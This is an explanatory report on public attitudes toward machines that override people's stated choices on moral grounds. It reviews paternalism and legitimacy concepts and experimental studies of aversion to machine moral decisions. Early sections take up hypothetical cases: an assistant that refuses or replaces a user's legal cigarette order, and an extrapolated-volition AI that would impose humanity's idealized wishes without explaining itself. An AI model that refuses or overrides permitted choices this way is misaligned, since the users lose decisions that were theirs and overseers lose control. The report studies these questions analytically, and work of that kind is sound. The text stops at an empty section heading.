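# Public attitudes toward machines overriding people's stated choices on moral grounds

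## What does it mean for a machine to override a person's stated choice on moral grounds?

Psychologists, economists and researchers in human–computer interaction study how people react when a machine overrides their choices for moral reasons. Some of these machines are in daily use, such as chat assistants that turn down requests and cars that limit what the driver can do. Others are only proposals, such as an AI that would act on what humanity would want if it were wiser. Researchers want to know when people tolerate being overridden, and whether they ever think the machine has a right to do it.

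A small case illustrates most of the distinctions. A woman tells the AI assistant on her phone that she wants to quit smoking. Three weeks later, on a bad evening, she asks it to order a carton of cigarettes. The assistant could place the order immediately, or first remind her of what she said or show her nicotine patches. It could also refuse, or order patches instead of cigarettes.

Her *stated choice*, cigarettes, is what she says she wants or selects at the time of the decision. Her *idealized preferences* are what she would want under better conditions, such as fuller information, more reflection or more self-control. The remark about quitting is evidence of these preferences, but she may have since changed her mind for good reasons, or said it to please her doctor. Nobody can observe an idealized preference, so a person or a program has to infer it. To *override* a stated choice is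 to refuse it, replace it or impose another outcome.

Some departures from a person's words don't feel like overrides. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that holds only lemonade. Most people would bring the lemonade, guessing that the friend would ask for it if she knew it was all there was. The smoker is a harder case because she already knows what she is choosing. If she lacks anything tonight, it is self-control, and she may not agree that she lacks it.

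Suppose she had also told the assistant, while she was still resolved to quit, to refuse any later order whatever she said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without that person's consent, and the only reason for it is the belief that it will do the person good. Her earlier instruction puts the second condition in doubt, because she arguably consented in advance to the refusal, even though it would still go against her stated choice.

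### For whose sake, by what standard, how strongly

A *paternalistic override* is meant to benefit the person overruled. An *other-regarding override* is meant to protect third parties or uphold a moral rule, as when the assistant refuses because the woman smokes indoors and her son has asthma. The two can be hard to distinguish. A ban on making cigarettes restricts the manufacturer to protect smokers who have accepted the risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as an impure form of paternalism. Some prohibitions protect nobody in particular, and their defenders support them because they think the conduct is wrong. Philosophers call this position legal moralism.

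The assistant could base the same refusal on different standards. It might apply the values of the company that designed it, which disapproves of tobacco, or a public rule, if the woman were below the legal age. It might also apply her own ideals, as far as it can work them out. Philosophers draw a related line between weak paternalism, which corrects the means people choose for ends they already hold, and strong paternalism, which corrects the ends. Making someone wear a seat belt is weak paternalism if she prefers safety to convenience. Forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in his hair is strong paternalism. The person refused often can't tell which standard was applied. The woman's order fails to arrive whether the assistant refused because she wants to quit or because its maker dislikes smoking, so she has to take the stated reason on trust.

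Interventions also differ in force. A machine can advise, steer, refuse or impose. Advice and steering are *soft interventions*. They leave the options open, so they are not overrides, but they belong on the same scale because a designer could choose them instead. Refusing and imposing are *hard interventions*, which remove an option or force one on the person. The effect of a refusal depends on the alternatives. The woman can walk to a shop, whereas a driver whose car will not start is stuck. In philosophy, "soft paternalism" is the view that interference is justified only to make sure that a person is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. This view can permit a hard intervention, such as physically holding a man back from a damaged bridge until someone finds out whether he knows of the damage.

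| Example | For whose sake | By what standard | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll software enrols new staff in a pension plan that they can easily leave | Their own | Their own ideals, as the employer guesses them | Steer |
| An assistant asked for a tobacco company's business plan opens with ethical questions | Others' | The designer's values | Advise |
| A car will not start until the driver fastens the seat belt | Mostly the driver's | A public rule | Refuse |
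| An assistant declines to help build a bomb | Others' | A public rule, which the designer shares | Refuse |
| An assistant cancels the cigarettes and sends patches | The smoker's | Her own ideals | Impose |

The business plan is an example from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI marks the moralizing answer as a violation and wants the model to write the plan. It argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith set a similar rule about people's own lives. They tell the model to look past immediate desires to a user's final goals, and they accept the kind of reliance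 on the model that a user "would endorse on reflection", which is an appeal to idealized preferences. Yet when someone chooses a legal but dangerous activity, Askell and Carlsmith want the model to voice concern and respect the decision. Under that guidance, the machine would probably bring the cigarettes, perhaps with a remark. Both companies keep some limits that no user can lift, mostly to prevent serious harm to other people.

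### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an ambitious plan for acting on idealized preferences. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him. Under the plan, an AI would act on people's *extrapolated volition*, the wishes they would have if they knew more, thought faster, had grown further together and were closer to the people they would like to be. It would act only where those wishes agree across humankind, weighted by strength, so a firm preference among 10 percent of people could offset a muddled one among 60 percent. Yudkowsky also describes the distance between an extrapolation and the person's actual decision. The distance is short if the person would readily agree after an explanation, medium if agreement would take long education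 and argument, and long if the person today would find the result incomprehensible. Refusing the cigarettes might be a short-distance extrapolation, since the person might readily agree by the next morning.

Yudkowsky would not let people override one another's choices in this way. He argues that a friend helping Fred should go no further than Fred would readily agree to, because people are poor at guessing what others think and have a strong urge to meddle. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to an AI. Its extrapolation of a person's wishes would give some weight to a momentary whim, but if the person's future self would predictably be horrified by that whim, the future self's view might prevail. On the three dimensions above, the AI would be overriding choices for everyone's sake, by the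 standard of people's own ideals, and with the power to impose the result. Yudkowsky hoped, however, that it would set a few background rules for the world and leave the details of individual lives alone.

Public acceptance matters to this plan both before and after the machine is switched on. One argument for the plan is that people who disagree about what is good might still agree in advance on the procedure. Arbital compares them to two scientists who dispute the mass of the electron but accept the same experimental method, and acknowledges that agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer. The same page reserves the idea for a later, well-understood AI and advises against trying it with the first. Keeping public acceptance afterwards would be difficult. Yudkowsky considers it guaranteed that something about the resulting future would horrify people alive now, as the America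 of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. He also thinks the system should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, since they ought to work out their own philosophies.

One safeguard is a "Last Judge", a single person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Another is that the system would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against being governed by extrapolation. But this second check relies on people's extrapolated wishes, not the stated wishes of the ordinary people who would live under the system and who answer surveys. Yudkowsky writes that the result would have "no moral authority" and that someone who disagreed with it would have no obligation to change their mind. He leaves open whether people who disagreed would tolerate it.

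### Liking the result and granting the right to decide

*Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide, even when they dislike the decision. Suppose the assistant refuses to order the woman's cigarettes. She would be granting it legitimacy if she were furious but still thought the decision was its to make. If she is glad of the refusal a week later, she may still think the assistant had no business interfering. She may also let the refusal stand that night because it is raining and the shop is far away, or keep using the assistant for years because it is good with her calendar. Neither shows that she thinks it was entitled to refuse.

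The sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a belief of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) recounts his view that such belief makes a social order more stable than self-interest or habit can. Many philosophers use the word for something that public opinion cannot establish. For John Rawls, it concerns whether the use of coercive power is justified. Joseph Raz's test is whether people would better follow the reasons they already have by obeying the authority than by deciding for themselves. Users' opinions don't settle whether an assistant passes that test. One with excellent judgment about smoking might come close to passing even if every user thought it impertinent. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, distinguishes the question of why people put up with others' power over them from the question of whether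 they should. Surveys and experiments bear on the first question.

Opinion may still have some bearing on the second. David Beetham, whose view falls between the two camps, holds that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of those subject to it. On his account, it would matter a good deal if most people believed that nobody should lose a choice without a way to appeal. Philosophers historically asked about the legitimacy of states. Many now ask about international institutions too, and Raz treats political authority as one case of a general kind of authority that a teacher can also have over her students. A shopping assistant is not much like a state, though, because its user can delete it. The comparison fits better when a system is harder to leave, and it fits best for an AI that governs by extrapolated volition.

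### What the different kinds of evidence measure

Much of the evidence on these attitudes comes from *vignette experiments*, in which participants judge a short story whose details the researchers vary at random. For example, half the participants might read that a doctor overruled a patient, and the other half that a computer program did. If nothing else differs, any gap between the two groups' ratings comes from that change. The method is inexpensive and good at isolating causes, but participants judge an imaginary event as bystanders, and people may tolerate a real refusal better or worse than they expect.

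People tend to rate a moral decision as less acceptable when a machine makes it than when a human does, which this report calls *aversion to machine moral decisions*. So if participants dislike a story in which a machine overrules somebody, they may be objecting to the machine, to the overruling, or to the combination. Separating these explanations requires four versions of the story, in which a human or a machine either complies or overrules. Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, a human who complies scores 5.5, a human who overrules 3.5, a machine that complies 5.0 and a machine that overrules 3.0. In this invented example, overruling lowers the score by two points for both humans and machines, and machines score half a point lower than humans in both cases. People would have a special objection to being overruled by a machine only if the last score were well below 3.0.

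Some experiments use real payments instead of a story. In a common design, one participant, the *choice architect*, decides which options or information a second participant gets, and this decision affects the second participant's earnings. These studies record how people treat each other when money is at stake, though the sums are usually small and the participants strangers. Opinion polls offer less control than experiments, but with a good sample they show what share of a country holds a view. That share can change with the wording of the question, and many respondents will never have thought about the subject before being asked. Records of use, such as complaints, cancellations and attempts to get round a restriction, come from people whom a real product has overruled. But price, habit and the lack of a better product also affect what these people do, so a customer who stays may not accept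 that the product has any right to decide for them.

Experimenters often report the size of a difference as *Cohen's d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the invented study, the half-point penalty for being a machine gives d ≈ 0.33, and the two-point penalty for overruling gives d ≈ 1.33. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the machine about 59 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. A rating of compliance would be higher than a rating of overruling about 83 percent of the time. Because d describes only the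 gap between the averages, the averages themselves also matter. Two groups can differ by a large d while both find the decision acceptable or both find it outrageous.

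## Do people object to machines making moral decisions?

People mostly do object, at least when researchers describe a life-and-death decision and ask whether a machine should make it. In 2018 the psychologists Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of the question in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, and researchers still disagree about how to explain the results. Bigman and Gray recruited participants in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks, and usually paid them 20 or 30 cents. In most of the studies, each participant read about either a human or a machine decision-maker and so did not compare the two directly.

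Participants then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it is appropriate for this decision-maker to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it "should be forbidden from making these decisions" (reverse-scored). Together, the ratings give a permissibility score. This score is fairly close to a measure of perceived legitimacy, because the statements are about who should decide, not whether the decision was a good one.

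In the first study, participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that in a new model of car either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make them. The program scored 2.80 and the driver 4.33, a gap of d = 1.60. This means a randomly chosen rating of the driver would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the program about 87 percent of the time. The comparison probably favors the human, though, because everyone is used to people driving.

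In the parole scenario, participants read about either CompNet, a government supercomputer, or a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. The text mentioned the prisoner's remorse and victims' emotional testimony, which a supercomputer seems poorly suited to weigh.

Other stories also gave the outcome. In the medical story, Jason, a child hit by a car, probably faces permanent paralysis. A new operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents in time. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. In the military story, a drone over a crowded suburb of Baghdad spots a man who looks like a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet decides to fire a missile, which fails to kill him and kills four children on their way to school.

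| Decision | Machine | Human | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving decisions | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| Surgery, the child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike, children die | 1.69 | 2.97 | about 1.2 |
| The same strike, compassion not mentioned | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.03 |
| Drone strike, good and bad endings combined | 1.90 | 3.53 | about 1.5 |
| Surgery, the child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |
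| Surgery, success rates given | 2.49 | 2.94 | about 0.4 |

The approximate values of d come from the published means and standard deviations. (For the first drone study the paper prints 1.26, which doesn't match them.)

Bigman and Gray gave their scenarios better endings to test whether people object because they expect machines to decide badly. In one version the missile kills the terrorist and causes only minor injuries to a few civilians. This raised the average rating from 2.37 to 3.08 but did not reliably narrow the gap between the colonel and the computer. In another version Jason recovers completely, and participants still rated HealthComp below Dr. Jones. HealthComp scored slightly lower for saving the child (2.71) than Dr. Jones did in the earlier study for losing him (2.81), though the two studies were worded differently, so the comparison is rough.

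The "aversion" in those scores is relative. Both Dr. Jones and Colonel Jones scored just below 3, the midpoint of the scale, when their decisions ended in disaster. Participants apparently had doubts about anyone making those decisions alone. The driving program, at 2.80, was about as acceptable as the doctor whose patient died.

### Do people object because machines lack minds?

Bigman and Gray argue that people object because they see machines as lacking a full mind. Earlier research had found that people judge minds by their *agency* (the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions) and their *experience* (the capacity to feel, including pain and fear). In the parole study, participants rated the committee and CompNet on six abilities of each kind, from 1 to 5. The committee scored 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience, while CompNet scored 2.73 for agency but only 1.20 for experience.

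To connect these ratings to permissibility, the researchers used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of one difference another difference can account for. They coded the machine as 1 and the committee as −1. Because the codes are two units apart, each coefficient is half the gap between the groups. The coefficient for permissibility was −0.80, for agency −0.57 and for experience −1.25. The next step was to predict permissibility from all three at once: the decision-maker, its perceived agency and its perceived experience. The published figures imply that, with the other two held constant, an extra point of agency went with about 0.68 more permissibility, and an extra point of experience with about 0.07. Multiplying each slope by the matching coefficient gives the part of the gap that runs through each kind of mind:

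−0.80 = (−0.57 × 0.68) + (−1.25 × 0.07) − 0.32 ≈ −0.39 − 0.09 − 0.32

By this calculation, perceived mind accounts for about 60 percent of the gap in the parole case, and the last term is the part it doesn't explain. In both surgery studies and the failed drone strike case, the unexplained part was too small to distinguish from zero.

These results don't prove that people object to a machine because they see less mind in it. Bigman and Gray assigned the decision-maker at random, but couldn't do the same with participants' opinions of its mind. Someone who hates the idea of a computer deciding parole may rate it lower on everything, including its ability to think. Or doubts about its competence may lower both the rating of its mind and approval of its role. There is a hint of this in the study with two endings, where participants saw more mind in the decision-maker when the strike succeeded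 (2.89 against 2.56), although the story described the decision-maker the same way in both versions.

The relative importance of the two dimensions also varies between studies. Agency accounted for most of the effect in the parole study, experience accounted for most of it in the failed drone strike study, and only agency had a reliable effect when Jason recovered. One reason may be that almost everyone rated the machines close to the minimum for experience. Because those ratings varied so little, the data provide little evidence about how people would rate a machine they thought had feelings.

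A better test is to vary how much mind a decision-maker appears to have and see whether people's permissibility ratings change. Bigman and Gray did this by describing a human, Colonel Jones, as high or low in agency and in experience. High agency raised his permissibility score from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. These experimental results support the explanation for human decision-makers.

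The same approach failed with a machine. Some participants heard HealthComp say in an expressive voice that it could feel emotions, while others heard it say in a flat voice that it could not. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility only rose from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that an emotional machine unnerved people, and that this cancelled out any benefit. Most participants may also not have believed the voice, since even the expressive HealthComp scored below 2 for experience. Bigman and Gray treat the result as inconclusive, which seems right.

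### Advice, expertise and the way the question is asked

People were more willing to accept a machine that only advised. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr. Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp. Bigman and Gray take the 32 as a sign of how stubborn the aversion is. But 68 people wanted the machine involved in some way, and 96 wanted the doctor to make the final decision.

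People were much more willing to choose the machine when it had a higher success rate than the doctor. In one study, participants chose between a doctor and a computer called HealthComp. When both had a success rate of 75 percent, 7 percent of participants chose HealthComp. That rose to 72 percent when HealthComp's success rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75 percent. More than a quarter still chose the doctor, whose decisions would turn out badly five times as often.

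The result was very different when another group rated permissibility and each person read about only one decision-maker, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 percent. Everyone was also told, for comparison, that doctors average 75 percent. The higher rate made no reliable difference. HealthComp at 95 percent scored 2.63, below the 2.94 for a doctor at 75 percent, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

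Part of the explanation is that people find a number easier to use when they can compare it with another. Psychologists call judging options side by side joint evaluation and judging one on its own separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, 95 against 75 percent is the most obvious difference between the options, so participants can only ignore it deliberately. Participants who see just one option mostly read "95 percent" as "good". The lack of response also doesn't look like a special prejudice against machines, because a better record didn't help the doctor either.

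However, the question also differed between the studies. Participants in the first said who should decide about this child, while those in the second said whether such a decision-maker should be allowed to decide at all. A parent could choose HealthComp for Jason because it is more likely to save him, and still think that computers should not be allowed to decide who undergoes surgery. Since the format and the question changed together, the results can't show how much each contributed. Asking people to rate the permissibility of both decision-makers side by side would help to separate the two effects.

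People do not always choose an algorithm over humans when told that it performs better, even when they could earn money from the better choice. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, offered participants in a German university laboratory a choice between an algorithm that succeeded 70 percent of the time and human experts who succeeded 60 percent of the time. Participants earned an extra €4 if the service succeeded. Each considered one of six services, ranging from picking recipes to reading MRI scans. The more serious the consequences of a mistake, the more often people chose the humans despite the worse odds. The algorithm's advantage of ten percentage points may have been too small to persuade them, whereas HealthComp had an advantage of twenty.

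An opinion poll question such as "Should AI be allowed to decide who gets surgery?" has people judge the AI on its own, so it will probably draw a harsher answer than a question that compares a doctor with an AI that has a better record. Neither format is the correct one, because a hospital board buying a system would compare it with its own doctors, but a patient told of the system's decision usually has nothing to compare it with.

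### How well the finding has held up

An obvious weakness of the 2018 studies is the leading wording of some stories. In the failed surgery and two of the drone studies, the human was described as having a "great capacity" for rational thinking and compassion, while the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion". Bigman and Gray repeated the failed drone strike without these descriptions, and the gap shrank only from 1.28 points to 1.12. The surgery study in which Jason recovers also left them out. The wording may have exaggerated the effect a little, but didn't create it.

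A more serious limit is that nearly all the stories involve death or serious injury, and the paper includes no comparison with decisions that have no moral side. People might object just as much to a machine making any important decision. Filiz and colleagues' results fit that reading, since their participants chose the algorithm less often as the stakes rose. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable* (2025) reports ratings of 100 uses of AI on a seven-point scale, and letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons came last at 1.31. There was no comparison with a human making that decision, and many people may also dislike the idea of a general making it.

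The studies also predate chatbots that can discuss a moral problem fluently. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026), people generally see systems such as ChatGPT as having moderate agency and very little ability to feel. People should therefore object less to a chatbot than to CompNet if they mind a machine's lack of agency, but fluency should make little difference if they mind its lack of feeling.

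Research since the arrival of ChatGPT suggests that people still distrust machines on moral questions, even now that machines write fluently. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants and found that people trusted moral advice less when it came from an AI than from a human. Even participants who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

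Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues used a scenario closer to the original hospital stories in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), which covers eight experiments with 5,837 participants. In their main story, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident, and a human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on. English-speaking participants approved of turning it off about 0.76 points more, on a seven-point scale, when the doctor was human. In a Czech sample, the difference was 0.52. When the doctor kept life support on, both groups approved about equally of human and robot doctors. None of the team's hypotheses held up consistently, and they describe the experiments as exploratory.

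Laakasuo and colleagues see the missing gap as a problem for the perceived-mind explanation. If machines lack the kind of mind that moral decisions require, people should disapprove of them whichever way they decide. This is a good objection, but it is weaker than it first seems because the two teams measured different things. Laakasuo's team asked whether the decision was right, while Bigman and Gray asked whether this decision-maker should be making it. Someone can think it was right to keep a patient alive and still believe that a robot should not have made that decision.

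In the same experiments, participants in Finnish and English-speaking samples approved less of turning off life support when an AI had recommended it, even though a human doctor had made the decision. People may resent a machine's advice when it replaces a human's but welcome it as an addition, which could explain why the 64 people wanted Dr. Jones to hear from HealthComp. HealthComp gave Dr. Jones a second opinion, whereas the AI in the life-support story took the place of a senior physician, so one fewer human had considered the case.

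People sometimes focus on the act itself and care little whether a human or an AI chose it. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) tested two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In the first, the trolley can be diverted so that it kills one person instead, and participants disliked an AI making that decision. In the second, saving the five means pushing a man off a footbridge to his death. Participants objected to pushing him, and it made little difference whether a human or an AI had made the decision.

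The direction of the finding has mostly held, with exceptions for some decisions. It is harder to tell whether the effect has shrunk, because the later studies used new stories and new scales. The gap was 22 percent of the scale's full length when Jason died and 18 percent when he recovered. In the life-support story, it was 13 percent for the English-speaking sample and 9 percent for the Czech one. The effect appears to have declined, but the difference between judging a decision and judging a decision-maker could also explain the smaller gaps.

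Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found an average resistance to AI of only d = −0.21. They argue that this resistance is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it. They studied consumers' responses to AI in general, so the figure isn't a fair estimate for surgery or drone strikes. Still, the d of 1.60 for driving looks like the top of the range by comparison. People may also behave differently when the moral decision is their own. Hüholt and Szech found that participants facing a real moral decision delegated it to an AI more often than to another person.

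### A machine that nobody has contradicted

No machine in Bigman and Gray's stories acts against anyone's stated choice. Nobody can reach Jason's parents to ask whether they want the operation. The prisoner presumably wants parole, but the text is about who should have the power to grant it. The ratings therefore measure objections to machines making the decision, not to machines overruling someone's choice.

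People can approve less of a robot than of a human even when the robot does what a person asks. In one of the life-support experiments, a terminally ill patient who can't breathe properly repeatedly tells the doctor that he doesn't want to suffer any more. A human or robot doctor then lets him die or causes his death, in one of four ways. Laakasuo and colleagues found that approval among the 830 participants was 0.43 points higher when the doctor was human. The difference was too small to distinguish from zero in only one case, when the doctor withdrew a respirator (0.29 points).

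## What makes a machine's moral role more or less acceptable?

People's dislike of machines making moral decisions depends on what job the machine has and how it seems to reason. In some experiments the dislike disappears, and in a few, people prefer the machine. Bigman and Gray's stories gave participants no reason to doubt the human's motives, and in most of the stories the machine made a life-or-death decision on its own. Other researchers have varied conditions like these and measured how much acceptance changed.

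### Impartiality

People who fear a biased decision might prefer a machine because it has no friends to favor. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, tested this with 212 people, nearly all students, from a University of Hamburg subject pool. Participants earned tokens by winning a coin toss (luck), counting zeros in a grid (effort) and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). The researchers then paired them, and a decision-maker had to divide each pair's tokens, which were worth real money.

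Each participant could ask for a human or an algorithm to decide. The human was another participant, who was paid a flat fee and told to "make a fair decision". The algorithm drew on a survey of 506 people in Britain and Germany. For example, when one person had earned tokens by effort and the other had none, 76 percent of those surveyed would have left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm had a 76 percent chance of doing the same.

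Participants chose the algorithm in about 64 percent of 1,152 choices. Fear of bias doesn't seem to be the reason. At the start, everyone picked a favorite of two paintings, a standard way in psychology to create an in-group and an out-group. Some participants then learned the human decider's pick and knew that the decider could see theirs. They chose the algorithm 63.9 percent of the time, against 63.3 percent for participants whose pick stayed secret. Yet they had noticed the risk of favoritism, since they rated the eventual decisions about a third of a point lower.

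Participants read that the algorithm would apply the views of several hundred people, while the alternative was one stranger. Another possible explanation is therefore that some of them preferred a crowd's judgment to an individual's and didn't mind whether a machine applied it. Chugunova and Luhan found no link between participants' appetite for risk and their choices, which is weak evidence against this. An algorithm built on one programmer's idea of fairness would make a cleaner comparison.

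After seeing the decisions, participants rated them on seven-point scales. With the content of the decision held constant, they rated a human's decision about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's and were more satisfied with it by a similar amount. Getting the decider they had asked for made no difference to their ratings. These gaps are small. In a second analysis, which added people who had no say in who decided, the difference in fairness halved and could have been due to chance.

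Inconsistency lowered ratings far more. A decision that followed no recognizable principle of fairness lost about 1.4 points, whether a human or the algorithm made it. Such decisions made up 13 percent of the algorithm's and 3 percent of the humans', because the algorithm drew a separate answer for each kind of token. Participants didn't much mind principles they didn't share, as long as the decider applied one consistently.

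People can choose a machine before it decides and still like its decisions slightly less than a human's afterwards. This matters for the hope, expressed on Arbital, that people could agree on a procedure in advance. The Hamburg students agreed to a procedure by a clear majority, but their agreement did not make the results seem fairer.

### Enforcing a rule or making a judgment

Someone who distrusts a machine's moral judgment might still want it to apply a rule that people have already settled. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, call this work moral compliance. In each of the first four of their five studies, participants read about a company where either an AI or a human checked that it kept to its ethical standards, and they responded more favorably to the AI. Among 259 people who read about an athletic shoe maker, willingness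 to buy averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with an executive (d = 0.26). Among 299 who read about a bank, a combined score for willingness to use the bank and appropriateness of the arrangement averaged 5.24 with the AI and 4.21 with the human (d = 0.73).

These stories may bias participants against the human, much as some of Bigman and Gray's may bias them against the machine. Participants read that money was at stake and, in several versions, that executives earned more when profits rose. Nyilasy and colleagues included these details deliberately because companies adopt such standards to guard against self-interest. The results therefore apply to humans with a reason to cheat.

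The researchers think the AI did better because people don't suspect it of ulterior motives. In the bank study, participants rated such motives at 3.02 for the AI and 4.36 for the human. To test this explanation, the researchers told some of another 601 participants that the AI or human in charge had previously put profit before ethics. If suspicion explained the gap, this accusation should have removed the AI's advantage. The advantage was 0.30 points with the accusation, almost the same as the 0.32 without it. But participants still suspected the accused human more than the accused AI (5.34 against 4.84), so the test provided little evidence for or against the explanation.

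In the fifth study, which compared the two kinds of work directly, 302 people in the United States imagined a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labor out of its supply chain. Half were told that the company had already signed up to outside standards and needed someone to apply them, and the other half that it had no standards yet and needed someone to set them. Participants then moved a slider between Everett, a human, and Evalu8, an AI, to show which they thought would lead to more ethical outcomes, with 100 as the strongest preference for the AI.

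On a 100-point scale, the average was 46.9 for applying standards and 34.5 for deciding on them (d = 0.34). The first average is too close to 50 to show an overall preference, but responses to that question had a standard deviation of 38, so many people moved the slider far to one side. Participants were roughly split over who should apply the standards, but leaned clearly toward Everett for deciding on them.

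Their reasons shifted in the same direction. When the job was enforcement, 35 percent mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent when the job was deciding on standards. The share who mentioned that moral matters need a human touch was 33 percent for enforcement and 52 percent for deciding on standards.

In all five studies the AI polices a company, and the participant is a customer or an onlooker. Most people presumably approve of a rule against forced labor and don't expect it to restrict them. Someone whose assistant refuses to order cigarettes is in the company's position, and these results provide little evidence of how the party being policed would feel.

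### Better results and a say in the decision

People may reject a machine because they assume, for example, that it will produce worse results or leave them no say. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, followed up three experiments in which their team had varied the expected benefit and people's control separately. In the earlier experiments, 1,192 people in Britain imagined that an expert or an algorithm would invest their money or pick them a date. The expected benefit was either high or low (a return of 20 or 2 percent, for instance), and participants either had the final say or were told they could not influence the decision. They rated how far they accepted the decision and the decision-maker, each from 1 to 7.

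Three experiments with two ratings each gave six comparisons. Having the final say raised acceptance in all six, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. A higher benefit reliably raised it in five. Whether the decision-maker was human made a reliable difference in only two, by less than half a point in both.

In the second investment experiment, participants without a final say accepted the algorithm less than the expert (4.29 against 5.07), while those with a final say accepted the two about equally (5.23 against 5.37). This is consistent with a special objection to being subject to a machine, but the pattern appeared in only one of the six comparisons, and an earlier experiment with the same story had not shown it. Nor did the algorithm in these stories override a choice anyone had made; people without a final say were left out of the decision.

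In the newer experiments, participants compared an expert and an algorithm side by side and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Schaap and Bosse report 841 participants in total, but the three samples they describe add up to 631.

| Decision | Average preference | Algorithm offers high / low benefit | Algorithm gives user / denies user the final say |
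|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 3.75 | 4.97 / 2.57 | 3.99 / 3.49 |
| Investing a real £1 | 4.09 | 5.11 / 3.07 | no reliable effect |
| Imagined date | 3.50 | 4.19 / 2.89 | 4.36 / 2.66 |

Relative to the scale's midpoint of 4, only the dating experiment shows a reliable preference for the human, and it is slight. Control mattered more than accuracy in that experiment, mattered a little for the imagined investment, and made no detectable difference when participants had a real pound to invest. A pound is a small stake, so people might want more control over their savings. Schaap and Bosse suggest instead that the results differ because everyone agrees on what makes a good investment, whereas what makes a good date is partly a matter of opinion. Moral decisions are probably closer to dating in this respect, so control would matter more for them than the investment results imply.

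Who has control also seems to matter. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, surveyed 296 people in three studies about 18 kinds of decision, including how long to send a criminal to prison and which advertisements to show. They told some participants that humans could override the computer and others that humans could not, but this made no difference to whether people wanted a computer to decide. However, the survey didn't specify which humans could override it, and a defendant doesn't obviously benefit if a court official can correct the machine. In the investment and dating stories, by contrast, the person affected had the final say.

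Giving people the final say over a machine can make decisions worse. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, had 292 people in Switzerland predict American students' mathematics scores with help from either an algorithm or another person of equal accuracy. Participants chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its answer. Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall, and participants were least likely to correct the worst predictions. Chicago Booth's summary of related research advises organizations to consider giving a human the final say when a decision has a clear moral impact. The prediction task had no moral side, but its results complicate that advice, because involving a human may make a decision more acceptable without improving it.

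Kramer and colleagues found that people were more likely to want a computer to decide if they thought highly of computers' abilities or had already heard of computers making that kind of decision. They then tried to create familiarity by giving 177 people a short article about kidney exchanges, in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors. On average, readers moved about half a point toward computers on a five-point scale.

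Oddly, an article that only said a computer could run an exchange shifted opinion more than articles that added that computers already did so or were thought to do it better. In a follow-up with 154 people, hearing that computers already ran exchanges moved opinion 0.78 points toward computers. But when people also heard that nobody yet knew whether computers did the job better, opinion moved 0.29 points toward humans. People seem to assume that a system in use works, unless they are told there is no evidence that it does.

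### Machines that weigh one outcome against another

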